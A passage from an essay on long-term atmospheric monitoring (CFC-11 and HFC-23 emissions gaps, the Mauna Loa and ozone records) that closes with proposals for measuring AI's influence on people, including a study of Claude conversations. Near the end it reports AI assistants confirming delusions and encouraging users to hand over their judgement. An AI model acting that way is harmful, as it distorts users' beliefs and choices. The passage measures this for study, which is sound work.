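At 24,300 tonnes per ppt, this is roughly 83,000 tonnes a year. Without any emissions, the level would have fallen by 4.4 ppt a year. (The result is slightly too high, because the stratosphere contains less CFC-11 than the air near the ground.)

Between 2002 and 2012 the level averaged about 247 ppt and fell by 2.1 ppt a year. The same calculation gives emissions of 64,000 tonnes a year, so annual emissions seem to have risen by about 19,000 tonnes.

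The least certain input is the lifetime, which could be anywhere from 43 to 67 years. The table gives the result for both extremes, in tonnes a year.

| Assumed lifetime | 2002–2012 | Mid-2015 to mid-2017 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 years | 88,600 | 105,700 | 17,100 |
| 52 years | 64,400 | 83,200 | 18,800 |
| 67 years | 38,600 | 59,100 | 20,500 |

The assumed lifetime changes total emissions by a factor of about two, but changes the increase by only a fifth. A constant error in the lifetime, like one in an instrument, largely cancels when one compares two dates. But if the lifetime changed between the two periods, the increase might not be real.

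### Unreported CFC-11

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported that atmospheric CFC-11 fell at a constant rate for ten years after 2002 and that the decline then slowed by half. They looked for the cause, because the decline should have become 1.5 to 2 times as fast after 2002. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so the only large source left should have been the bank, the CFC-11 still held in old foams and equipment, and emissions from it should have fallen as it emptied.

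To estimate emissions, they divided the atmosphere into three boxes, one for the lower atmosphere of each hemisphere and one for the stratosphere, with air moving between them at fixed rates. Using a lifetime of 57.5 years, they found emissions of 54,000 tonnes a year for 2002–2012 and 67,000 for 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year. The simple calculation gives a larger increase, probably mostly because it uses slightly later years, when the decline had slowed further.

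An instrument fault was unlikely to explain the slowdown, because all three of the systems NOAA uses to measure CFC-11 showed it. Repeated tests of stored air also suggest that the systems' scales stayed constant to within 0.1 or 0.2 ppt from 2010 to 2017, whereas the slowdown was about 1 ppt per year.

A change in air movement was a more serious possibility. If less CFC-11 had reached the stratosphere, where it breaks down, its level near the ground would have fallen more slowly even without new emissions. Montzka and colleagues tested this in several ways.

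People emit CFC-11 almost entirely in the northern hemisphere, so the north always has slightly more of the gas. After 2012 the difference between the hemispheres grew by 50 percent. Measurements of other long-lived gases gave no sign that mixing across the equator had weakened, so extra emissions in the north were the more likely cause.

The team also simulated the spread of CFC-11 with detailed models driven by recorded weather from 2000 onwards. When they held emissions at the 2012 rate, the simulated level fell faster than the real one and the simulated difference between the hemispheres did not grow. They concluded that changes in air movement explained part of the slowdown but not all of it, and that the true increase in emissions might be as little as half of 13,000 tonnes.

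The weekly air samples from Mauna Loa provided more evidence because they included polluted air, which Keeling had discarded. In autumn, some of the air there comes from eastern Asia and carries industrial gases such as HCFC-22, a refrigerant, and dichloromethane, a solvent. The levels of these two gases had risen and fallen together every autumn since 2009, but CFC-11 began to follow them only after 2012.

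The gas could still have been either newly produced or leaked from the bank. The bank held about 1.42 million tonnes in 2008, so emissions of 54,000 tonnes were a leak of 3.8 percent a year. Without new production, the bank would have shrunk to about a million tonnes by 2015, and emissions of 67,000 tonnes would have been a leak of 6.5 percent. There is no obvious reason for old foam to leak that much faster. Demolishing buildings does release CFC-11, but it should have raised emissions first in the rich countries that used most of the gas in the 1970s, and American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Some factories make CFC-11 by accident while producing other chemicals, but Montzka and colleagues expected the amounts to be small. They concluded that somebody was producing CFC-11 without reporting it. Their argument depends on having considered every alternative, but the Mauna Loa samples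 support the conclusion independently.

### Tracing the source to eastern China

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from stations close enough to industry to detect individual plumes of pollution. The two most useful were Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Hateruma, a small Japanese island east of Taiwan. CFC-11 rose briefly at both whenever a plume passed, and these spikes grew after 2012. Stations in Europe, North America and Australia showed no such increase, and their readings were consistent with declining emissions nearby, as Rigby told Science News in *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*.

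A spike shows that there is a source upwind, and a weather model can show where the air came from. The usual method is to simulate releasing thousands of particles at the station at the time of a reading and trace them back through the recorded winds of the previous days or weeks. Emissions from a province would have strongly affected the reading if many of the particles passed close to the ground there, and would have had no effect if none did.

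Each reading then gives an equation. Suppose there are only two regions, which emit a and b thousand tonnes a year, and the model calculates how strongly each affects the station on two days:

Monday: 2a + 0.5b = 15 ppt above background

Tuesday: 0.5a + b = 5.5 ppt above background

The only solution is a = 7 and b = 2. Real studies have thousands of readings, many more regions, and errors in both the wind data and the measurements, so researchers look for the emissions that fit best overall. If a region's air never reaches a station, its emissions have a coefficient of zero in every equation, so any value for them fits equally well.

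CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces, according to the researchers' account in Dialogue Earth, *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. The rise in eastern China accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the global increase.

Nobody could locate the rest of the increase. Large parts of the world had no station that could have detected it, and according to The Conversation (2019), the study exposed shortcomings in the networks for measuring regional emissions. The size of the remainder is also uncertain. If weather inflated the estimate of the global increase by as much as Montzka and colleagues thought possible, the true increase would be about 6,500 tonnes, and eastern China could account for all of it.

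Emissions soon fell again. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) used the same two stations and found that eastern China emitted 5,000 tonnes in 2019, compared with about 7,200 a year before 2013. In the same issue of *Nature*, Montzka's group reported that global emissions had dropped by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000. They estimated that the unreported production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the bank, which will leak for decades.

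Air measurements revealed the extra emissions about five years after they began and traced about half of them to one region a year later. Detection was slow, but the reports submitted to the Ozone Secretariat would not have revealed the emissions at all. The timing suggests that publicity and Chinese enforcement ended most of the production, although air measurements cannot show why emissions fell.

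### The gap in HFC-23

A larger, unresolved discrepancy concerns HFC-23, one of the HFCs that the Protocol now covers. Over a century, this gas traps more than 12,000 times as much heat as the same mass of carbon dioxide. Factories that make HCFC-22 produce most of it unintentionally, in amounts equal to 1 to 4 percent of their HCFC-22 output. Under the Kigali Amendment, countries must destroy this HFC-23 "to the extent practicable".

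The mass balance is more reliable for HFC-23 than for CFC-11, because HFC-23 lasts about 230 years and nearly all of it is still in the air. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, give a level of 36.8 ppt in 2023, up by 0.97 ppt in a year. So emissions were about

0.97 + 36.8 / 230 = 1.13 ppt a year

One ppt of HFC-23 in the atmosphere is about 12,400 tonnes, which gives emissions of 14,000 tonnes. An error of a fifth in the gas's lifetime would change this estimate by only about 400 tonnes. The paper's model gives 14,200 tonnes, with an uncertainty of 700. Emissions calculated from known sources and reported destruction are only 1,600 to 3,700 tonnes.

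The newest figures are similar. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) puts global HFC-23 emissions at about 14,000 tonnes in each year from 2022 to 2024, down from a peak of 17,000 in 2018 and 2019. Its bottom-up estimate is 1,500 to 3,500 tonnes. For 2024, countries reported that their factories had generated 23,809 tonnes of HFC-23 and released 1,003, or about 4 percent. If the factories released all the measured emissions except the 500 to 2,500 tonnes that the panel attributes to other sources, they released about half of the HFC-23 they generated.

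In the twenty years before 2015, the two kinds of estimate agreed to within about 700 tonnes on average. In the later part of that period, much of the destruction took place under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme that paid for emission cuts in developing countries and verified them. A gap opened in 2015 and reached about 15,000 tonnes within five years. Over the same years, a few developing countries reported destroying over 15,000 tonnes a year more than before, but measured emissions rose.

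Overstated destruction is therefore the most obvious explanation. Some of the reported destruction must be real, though, because it exceeded the gap by about 4,000 tonnes a year from 2015 to 2019. An unknown source is also possible, but the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel has found no significant new source since 2015.

The table compares top-down estimates for 2023 with the emissions countries reported, in tonnes. The European and Australian reports went to the UN climate convention, and the European one is for 2022.

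| Region | Measured | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern China | 5,600 ± 700 | 900 (all of China) |
| South Korea | 230 ± 20 | less than 10 |
| Western Japan | 100 ± 70 | less than 10 (all of Japan) |
| North-western Europe | 150 ± 40 | 20 |
| North Korea | 10 ± 10 | 8 |
| Australia | 25 | 55 |

Most of these regions emitted more than they reported, but only eastern China's excess is large, at about 40 percent of the global gap. Australia emitted less than it reported.

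Together, the regional measurements cover only 6,100 of the 14,200 tonnes. The remaining 8,100 tonnes are unlikely to come mainly from factories in Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia and the United States, the producing countries without recent measurements. These countries account for only 1,700 tonnes, or about 7 percent, of the HFC-23 that countries report generating, so they could not explain the remainder even if they released all of it. The rest must come from parts of China and other countries that the stations do not cover, from unreported HFC-23 generation, or from an unidentified source. Reporting HFC-23 generation is voluntary, and some countries known to make HCFC-22 do not report it.

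### What measurements of the air cannot establish

Air measurements can show that emissions from a region are too high, but they cannot identify a factory, so people still have to visit the sites. By the time a plume reaches Gosan, it has travelled hundreds of kilometres and mixed with air from many other places. Rigby and colleagues could not even tell which industry was responsible for the CFC-11, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. Reports by *The New York Times* and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had pointed to Chinese manufacturers of insulating foam. The Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal plants.

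Atmospheric measurements also cannot show how much of a gas people produce. Most of the CFC-11 in new foam stays there for years, so the estimate of how much the illegal producers added to the bank of stored gas has a wide range.

Measurements cannot prove that anyone cheated. Operators may have vented the gas secretly, their incinerators may have often broken down, or officials may have used a poor formula, and the difference between 5,600 and 900 tonnes would look the same in the air in each case. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel says that countries do not describe their methods in enough detail for it to be confident that they all estimate the same thing. In 2024 China reported 938 tonnes from 23 facilities and India reported none, and the panel cannot fully explain why emissions per plant differ so much.

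A top-down estimate is also of limited use without a bottom-up one. Emissions of 67,000 tonnes of CFC-11 were suspicious because reported production was almost zero. The amount alone would not have been suspicious, since old foams were expected to leak tens of thousands of tonnes.

### Decisions on new stations

More stations would at least cover regions whose emissions current stations can't detect. After the CFC-11 case, the treaty's scientific panel concluded in a white paper that regional monitoring was insufficient to identify the sources of unexpected emissions. According to Dulguerov and colleagues, the treaty's members responded in 2021 by asking for a study of the gaps, the options and the costs. In 2023 they asked for a map of possible station sites. In 2024 they encouraged the evaluation of suitable sites and allowed the Vienna Convention's research fund to pay for monitoring controlled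 substances. They also asked the Multilateral Fund to consider supporting a few pilot projects.

In November 2025 the members asked the Ozone Secretariat to continue evaluating sites and to prepare for work at them with interested countries, and gave it $100,000 for this in 2026. They asked the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee to consider the estimated costs of stations when reviewing funding for pilot projects, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel to include a scenario for such projects in its estimate of the fund's needs. They also requested another report on HFC-23, after a discussion that IISD describes as one of the more contentious at that meeting. They invited, but did not require, countries that make HCFC-22 and had not yet explained how they estimate their emissions to do so.

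Over four years, the decisions had therefore moved from studying gaps to choosing sites, but they provided little money for building anything. Pilot projects now have to compete with other demands for money. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), the panel first estimated that the Multilateral Fund would need 1.28 to 1.76 billion dollars for 2027–2029, including monitoring. The members approved 695 million, about half of that or less. As of June 2026, the WMO and the fund's secretariat were still discussing whether the WMO would run the pilot projects.

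Another obstacle besides money is that the 2025 decision makes participation voluntary, so a country that does not want its emissions measured can decline to host a station. Stations in neighbouring countries can partly make up for this, as Gosan and Hateruma did for eastern China, but only where the wind carries the emissions to them.

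## Keeping a record going for decades

The stations that the Montreal Protocol's members are now planning would need decades of readings to show a slow trend. Mauna Loa and Halley already have records that long. Yet funders have nearly ended Keeling's record several times, and the ozone network is losing stations.

### Why one more year is hard to justify

Adding one more year to a long record brings little benefit that a funder can see. Work by Weatherhead and colleagues implies that, for a steady trend, the uncertainty of the estimate is inversely proportional to the record's length to the power 3/2. The 11th year therefore reduces the uncertainty by 13 percent, the 31st by 5 percent and the 69th by only 2 percent. By this measure, a new project will nearly always look like a better use of money than continuing an old record.

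The calculation assumes that the trend continues unchanged, but people keep long records partly to find out whether it does. From 2002 to 2012, CFC-11 declined so steadily that a reviewer could reasonably have called the measurements routine. Then the decline slowed, and Montzka's group could recognise the change only because they had ten years of steady decline to compare it with.

Some uses of a record cannot be foreseen. According to the Scripps CO2 Program, Charles David Keeling used the Scripps record in the mid-1990s to show that the growing season in the northern hemisphere had lengthened, and that land or ocean outside the northern tropics was absorbing more carbon dioxide than expected. The growing-season result came from a gradual change in the seasonal cycle since the early 1960s. A grant proposal in 1964 could not have promised that result, and if the readings had not been taken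 at the time, later funding could not have replaced them.

Occasional surveys can take much longer than frequent measurements to reveal a trend, even if they look cheaper. In Mongabay's *Scientists mark 50th Anniversary of the Keeling Curve* (2008), Ralph Keeling writes that if scientists had measured carbon dioxide only as often as they surveyed the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, convincing evidence of the rise would have taken decades instead of a few years. Ships had made the main survey of those currents, at about 25° north, in 1957, 1981, 1992, 1998 and 2004. On that schedule, a scientist in 1980 would have had only the 1957 carbon dioxide reading.

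### Keeling's dispute with his funders

The Scripps programme's own history states that its measurements have continued without interruption since the late 1950s, but also describes a shutdown in 1964, after Congress ordered budget cuts. The shutdown would have been permanent if Keeling had not pushed hard to restart the work. The Mauna Loa record has no monthly averages for February to April 1964.

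The three missing months matter, even in a record of more than 800, because carbon dioxide is high in spring. A plain average of the other nine months of 1964 would be about 0.4 ppm too low, almost half of a typical year's rise at the time. Scripps avoids most of this error by estimating the missing months from the seasonal cycle, but the estimates could not remove the doubt about the apparent slowdown of the early 1960s.

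Through the 1970s and 1980s, officials at the National Science Foundation and NOAA tried to transfer all carbon dioxide monitoring to NOAA. The Department of Energy rescued the Scripps programme, but the programme's funding was never very secure and came with conditions that Scripps calls "occasionally bizarre". One was a "mandated convergence" with NOAA, and another required Keeling's group to make two new discoveries a year from the records.

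The second condition, announcing two findings a year, suits a series of experiments better than a continuous record. Keeling's group could discover the yearly rise in carbon dioxide only once, and the lengthening of the growing season took more than thirty years to show up in the data. The condition also gives a group a reason to report every small fluctuation, when its job is to separate trends from noise.

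The officials' position was more reasonable than this condition suggests. The NSF exists to fund new research, and it could not support every useful measurement forever. NOAA had a lasting duty to observe the atmosphere, and running two programmes on one mountain looked like paying twice for the same measurement. According to Ralph Keeling, the observatory might have closed in the 1960s if his father had not persuaded funders and scientists that its work was more than "routine monitoring".

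The need for calibration is the best argument against sharply separating monitoring from research. An operator who only had to fill in the daily log would have had no reason to look for the calibration errors that Keeling's group found in 1974. NOAA's staff found comparable faults in their own scale, so the work can be done outside a university, but it does seem to need people who use the data and will notice when something is wrong.

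In its history, Scripps draws two further lessons from the dispute. Peer review was a smaller problem than the agencies' changing priorities, since Keeling's proposals usually got good reviews. Coordination between agencies also made things worse. The most serious threat came in the early 1980s, when the NSF, NOAA and the Department of Energy were working together to put all the measurements under NOAA. Scripps is not a neutral source, but the reasoning is sound, because three funders who agree can end a programme that any one of them might have kept funding.

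### Mauna Loa since 2010

The programme's funding became precarious again in the early 2010s, when NSF support ended and the budget fell by about half. In 2013 Ralph Keeling appealed to the public for donations. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, and his wife Wendy later gave 500,000 dollars over five years, a modest sum for one of the best-known records in science.

The next interruption came when Mauna Loa began to erupt late on 27 November 2022. Lava soon cut the observatory's road and power line, and both the Scripps and the NOAA measurements stopped. In December staff started measuring on Maunakea, a neighbouring volcano about 34 kilometres to the north, and NOAA's readings on Mauna Loa resumed in July 2023. NOAA's figure for the seasonal peak in May 2023 therefore comes from Maunakea.

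The Maunakea site is about 800 metres higher than the observatory, but both sample well-mixed Pacific air, so any difference between their readings should be small compared with a yearly rise of more than 2 ppm. The substitution worked because carbon dioxide is well mixed and a suitable summit was nearby. If Halley had lost its Dobson instrument in 1980, no nearby site could have continued its record.

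The US administration has since proposed, for both 2026 and 2027, to abolish NOAA's research office, which runs the observatory on Mauna Loa and its sister stations in Alaska, in American Samoa and at the South Pole. Dandan (2026) reports in *Proposed NOAA cuts could hit Pacific weather forecasts, fisheries and coral programs* that the 2027 proposal would cut more than a billion dollars from NOAA and end dozens of programmes.

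Closing these stations would damage ozone measurements as well as the carbon dioxide record, because NOAA calibrates the world's standard Dobson instrument on Mauna Loa. The ozone assessment is also vulnerable, since two of its four co-chairs work for NOAA and NASA, and the NOAA laboratory that hosts it is part of the research office.

Congress refused to abolish the office for 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill for 2027, published in November 2026, would also keep it, according to *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents* (Gerard, 2026). Alan Gerard, a meteorologist who used to work at a NOAA laboratory, reads the draft as keeping funding for NOAA, NASA and the NSF at about 2026 levels or slightly above. The bill still had to pass the full Senate and the House and get the president's signature, although the 2027 budget year had begun on 1 October.

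Congress has also rescued a federally funded ocean research network (Mulkey, 2026, *One federal research network got a reprieve. Others may not*). These rescues are encouraging, but each lasts only until the next budget. A record that needs fifty years of funding has to survive fifty budget decisions, any one of which can end it.

### The shrinking ozone network

The ozone network faces a slower loss, which no single vote could prevent. In September 2026 WMO warned that the number of ground stations tracking the ozone layer's recovery was falling, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). The warning came with the news that the 2025 ozone hole was small. Such good news probably makes it harder to raise money for stations, although ozone recovery is harder to detect than ozone loss was.

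The decline was difficult to see even for specialists. WMO's *Report of Part I of the Twelfth Meeting* (2024) summarises talks given to the Ozone Research Managers, the scientists who review monitoring for the ozone treaties. One speaker said very few Dobson stations had stopped sending data in the previous three years, and the number of stations with Brewer instruments had not dropped significantly. Another, who helps run the European Brewer network, reported that stations were submitting fewer Brewer observations. Both could be right, since a station that sends fewer readings is still counted as a station.

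The instruments are becoming harder to replace. Participants at the same meeting heard that production of Brewers had ended, as production of Dobsons had before. When one wears out, its owner must find a used one or switch to another type. Participants recommended moving unused Dobsons and Brewers to places that need them and developing cheaper alternatives.

Weather balloons that carry small ozone sensors up through the ozone layer have similar difficulties. Stations in Indonesia and two in Japan have stopped launching them, and Irene in South Africa and Lauder in New Zealand launch them less often. These losses are mostly in the tropics and the southern hemisphere, where coverage was already thin. Many of the scientists who run the balloon stations are also close to retirement, and their institutions rarely replace them with other scientists.

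Japan's regional calibration centre served Asia and the south-west Pacific until it closed. No station stopped measuring because of the closure, and a comparison campaign still took place at Tsukuba in 2026 with help from the Vienna Convention's trust fund. Dulguerov and colleagues nevertheless call the closure a significant risk. The effect may not be obvious until around 2031, when the region's Dobson instruments are due for another campaign and someone else must organise it.

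Satellites can't make up for these losses, because ground stations are needed to detect drift in the satellites' measurements. The satellites are also old. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) lists Aura (launched in 2004), Suomi NPP (2011) and NOAA-20 (2017). NASA planned for Aura to work for about five years. Aura carries the instrument that measures chlorine monoxide and supplied the data for Wang and colleagues' evidence of recovery.

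The treaty's members have known about this risk since at least 2008, when UNEP's *Decision VIII/2* recorded scientists' fear of serious gaps in the data once that generation of satellites went out of service. The gap has come later than the scientists feared, largely because some satellites lasted far longer than planned. In 2024 the International Ozone Commission was still asking for a strategy to continue the satellite measurements.

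### Which safeguards worked

When the agencies wanted a single carbon dioxide programme, Keeling argued that NOAA's might have problems one day, and that the measurements were important enough to justify two parallel sets at the same site. The budget proposals for 2026 and 2027 have shown that he was right about the risk to NOAA's programme.

As a rough calculation, if each programme has a 2 percent chance of closing in any year, one programme alone has a 36 percent chance of lasting 50 years. With two, the chance that at least one lasts is 60 percent. But if the survivor keeps the record going while people restore the other within a year, the record breaks only when both close in the same year, and its chance of lasting 50 years rises to 98 percent. Most of the benefit therefore comes from being able to restore one programme while the other continues the record.

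The calculation assumes that the two programmes fail for unrelated reasons, but on Mauna Loa they share a road and a power line, and the same government largely funds both. The eruption stopped both at once, and closing the observatory could do the same.

Running old and new instruments side by side at Halley in 1982 exposed an error in the new Dobson's calibration. NASA failed to keep such an overlap in its series of ozone-mapping satellite instruments, and none was working from December 1994 to July 1996. Other satellites and the ground stations kept measuring through the gap, so scientists could still connect the records from before and after it. This would be harder today if a similar gap opened while the ground network was shrinking.

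**Open archives.** The World Ozone and Ultraviolet Radiation Data Centre in Canada holds over 900,000 files and reports from 547 stations, many of which no longer operate. Anyone can still use and recalculate their readings. Archiving failed in the case of Halley, whose readings from the years of the decline were missing when NASA needed them.

An archive needs secure funding too. The international network that tracks changes in atmospheric composition moved its data from NOAA to NASA to guarantee they would be kept long term. The move may well have been sensible, but Congress funds both agencies through the same annual bill, so a copy in another country would protect the data better.

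Through the Vienna Convention, governments have committed to making the Global Ozone Observing System "fully operational". This gives scientists a regular meeting where they can report gaps, and a body that has to respond. But Japan still closed its calibration centre, and the commitment brings in very little money. From 2003 to April 2024 the trust fund received 912,674 dollars from 16 countries, or about 43,000 dollars a year. The Multilateral Fund's budget for the next three years is about 760 times that total.

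In April 2024 the trust fund had 14 new proposals to consider and $277,248 left, enough for five grants at the maximum of $50,000. The UN climate convention contains a similar promise to support systematic observation, but there were still proposals to close Mauna Loa.

Scripps credits its programme's survival partly to a university's freedom to seek money from many sources. The Department of Energy stepped in when the NSF and NOAA wanted to end the programme, and private donors helped when federal support fell. In February 2024, five South American countries used a trust fund grant to repair and compare their Brewer ozone instruments in Brazil, while Spain's weather service supplied a reference instrument and trained the operators.

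Funding a record from several sources protects it less than it seems to if each funder expects another to pay the basic costs. Donors and research agencies prefer projects with a beginning and an end, such as a campaign, a new instrument or a five-year grant. For most of these records, a national government has paid the staff who do the routine work, such as changing gas cylinders.

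## What is already measured about AI and human influence

Governments pay for most of the long records of carbon dioxide and ozone, but no government keeps a record of how much influence people have over the economy, culture and the state. Researchers have proposed things to measure, and there are a few data series about AI, which go back at most a few years. Much older economic and political statistics might also show a change in that influence.

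### Proposed indicators

Kulveit and colleagues, who hypothesize that people could lose influence step by step, suggest economic, cultural and political indicators. The table lists five, each with the closest data anyone collects.

| Proposed indicator | Does anyone collect it? | Closest existing data |
|---|---|---|
| Share of major corporate decisions that AI makes | No | Surveys of whether firms use AI |
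| Money that AI systems spend without supervision | No | None |
| Share of widely consumed content that people make | Only for published content | Estimates of AI-written web pages |
| Complexity of legislation | Occasionally | Academic studies of legal codes |
| AI's role in legal and security bodies | In small part | Lists of AI uses at US civilian agencies |

A company would struggle to report how many of its major decisions AI makes. If a director signs a plan that an AI system wrote, and would have signed almost any plan it produced, the minutes still record a human decision. Unsupervised spending is easier to define because payments are recorded, but banks would have to mark the payments that AI systems start on their own.

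Old laws are public, so anyone can measure the complexity of past legislation. *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (Katz et al., 2020) found that federal law in the United States and Germany grew considerably between 1994 and 2018, before AI could draft it. Further growth would therefore be weak evidence of AI influence unless it were clearly faster than growth in that period.

Secrecy is the obstacle to measuring human influence in security bodies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect a subtle loss of control until they have ceded authority. It argues that researchers need to define this loss formally, even if only for military systems, and that long-running studies might then help them detect it early.

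No such definition is in general use. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that human control has no agreed numerical measure. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formula for one person who takes advice from an AI system. Simplified, it is

loss = what the person could have achieved alone − what the person can now expect to achieve

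Both terms are judged by the goals the person had at the start. If someone could have reached 80 points on their own scale and can expect 65 after years of relying on the system, the loss is 15. The goals are held fixed, like a calibration scale, because a person whose goals had shifted towards the AI's advice would otherwise seem to have lost nothing. The formula does not measure that shift, which the paper leaves to future work. It also defines the loss without giving a way to measure it, because nobody can observe what the person would have achieved alone.

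The *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, by some of the researchers who proposed the original hypothesis, collects possible warning signs from the news, such as Albania's appointment of an AI "minister" and the AI industry's lobbying. The roundup is useful for ideas about what to measure, but a list of striking events, like a single low October ozone reading at Halley, gives no normal level for comparison.

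### Use, dependence and effect

Scientists separately tracked the amount of CFCs that factories emitted, the amount that had accumulated in the air, and the amount of ozone they destroyed. The corresponding quantities for AI are how much people use it, how far they have come to depend on it, and how it changes who makes decisions.

AI use is the easiest thing to measure, and most existing series measure it, but it is a poor guide to influence. AI may have less influence on a firm that uses it every day to correct spelling than on one that uses it twice a year to choose which factories to close.

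Dependence on AI can grow even when use is steady, just as a long-lived gas can build up in the atmosphere while emissions stay constant. A firm that has used AI for five years may have lost the employees who knew how to do the work without it. A direct measure of dependence would be how long a firm, court or ministry could keep working if its AI systems stopped, but nobody seems to collect this data.

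Data on effects are nearly as scarce. The US Census Bureau has twice asked firms whether AI changed their total employment. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that in the winter of 2023–24, 2.8 percent said it had increased employment, 2.6 percent said it had decreased it, and 94.6 percent saw no change. Two years later the figures were 2.3, 2.0 and 95.7 percent, although far more firms were using AI by then. This is good evidence against large early job losses inside the firms that answered. But the surveys would miss jobs lost at a firm whose customers had moved to a competitor with better AI, and they don't measure what employees decide.

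### The study of Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest and most direct attempt to measure AI's effect on people's own judgement. It analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write the paper by Kulveit and colleagues.

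Under one definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. For example, someone may be deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, press them into putting economic needs first, or write a public comment for them that does not match their position. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so a driver who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered.

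A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could disempower someone. They rated each of three kinds as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Kind of potential | Example of a severe case | Share of conversations rated severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% |
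| Distorted value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |

They also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, reliance on it, and personal vulnerability. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. The reliance rating is one of the few existing measures of dependence, but it covers only individuals.

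A small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest using fixed written instructions. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message the AI had written. Finally, the models summarised the conversations and grouped similar ones, so that the researchers could read descriptions of groups instead of private chats.

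About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed potential for harm of at least moderate severity, as did about 5 percent of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was under 1 percent for software, which made up around 40 percent of all conversations. Signs of actual harm were much rarer. Users appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and to have taken actions that did not fit their values in 0.018 percent. Sharma and colleagues regard these as lower bounds, since someone who regrets following advice may never return to tell the AI.

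The margin of error for the 0.048 percent is narrow, from 0.045 to 0.052 percent, but it covers only sampling error. Rating errors could be much larger. The model's ratings were within one severity level of a human's in over 95 percent of test cases, so a "moderate" conversation that the model called "severe" counted as agreement. Rating errors especially affect the figures for rare categories. The 0.076 percent for severely distorted beliefs is about 1,140 conversations. If the model had wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those 1,140 would be mistakes. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture, not precise rates.

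Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so the researchers looked for change over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down, from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but the rate stayed below 10 percent.

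The cause of the rise is uncertain. More of the later conversations concerned personal matters, but the rate also rose within personal subjects, so the change of subject cannot explain all of it. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out at about the time of the rise, but the rate rose gradually over several months. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. For instance, as the models made fewer simple errors, fewer people would have left ratings to complain about them, and personal conversations would have become a larger share of those rated.

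Keeling faced a similar doubt about his selected hours on Mauna Loa, and settled it by recalculating the trend with nearly all his data. Nobody can do the same for this study, because the unrated conversations from 2024 are no longer available. The study also covers only one company's product, and each conversation is analyzed separately, so the results cannot show how a person changes from month to month. Its rating instructions are public, however, and other companies could apply them to their own data.

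Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more thumbs up than average. Those who had adopted distorted beliefs also rated their conversations above average, while those who had acted against their values rated them well below. A survey asking people whether AI was harming their judgement might therefore get the opposite of the true answer.

### Series that could become baselines

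The US Census Bureau has the best-known data series on business use of AI. Every two weeks it surveys 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million, so each business is surveyed every twelve weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In September 2023, 3.7 percent of businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the figure was about 10 percent.

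In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking firms about their use of AI in "any business function", and the measured share using it jumped from about 10 to 17 percent. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the jump to the new wording, not to a surge in use. On the new question, the share rose from 17.3 percent that month to 24.6 percent in late September and early October 2026, according to Census figures republished in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The change of wording therefore raised the measured share about as much as eleven months of real growth did.

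The new wording was probably an improvement, like Keeling's move to a better calibration scale. But Keeling could recalculate his old readings, while the Bureau cannot go back to 2024 and ask firms a different question. The Bureau could have measured how much the new wording changed the results by putting both questions to similar groups of firms for a few months, much as Shanklin ran two Dobson instruments side by side.

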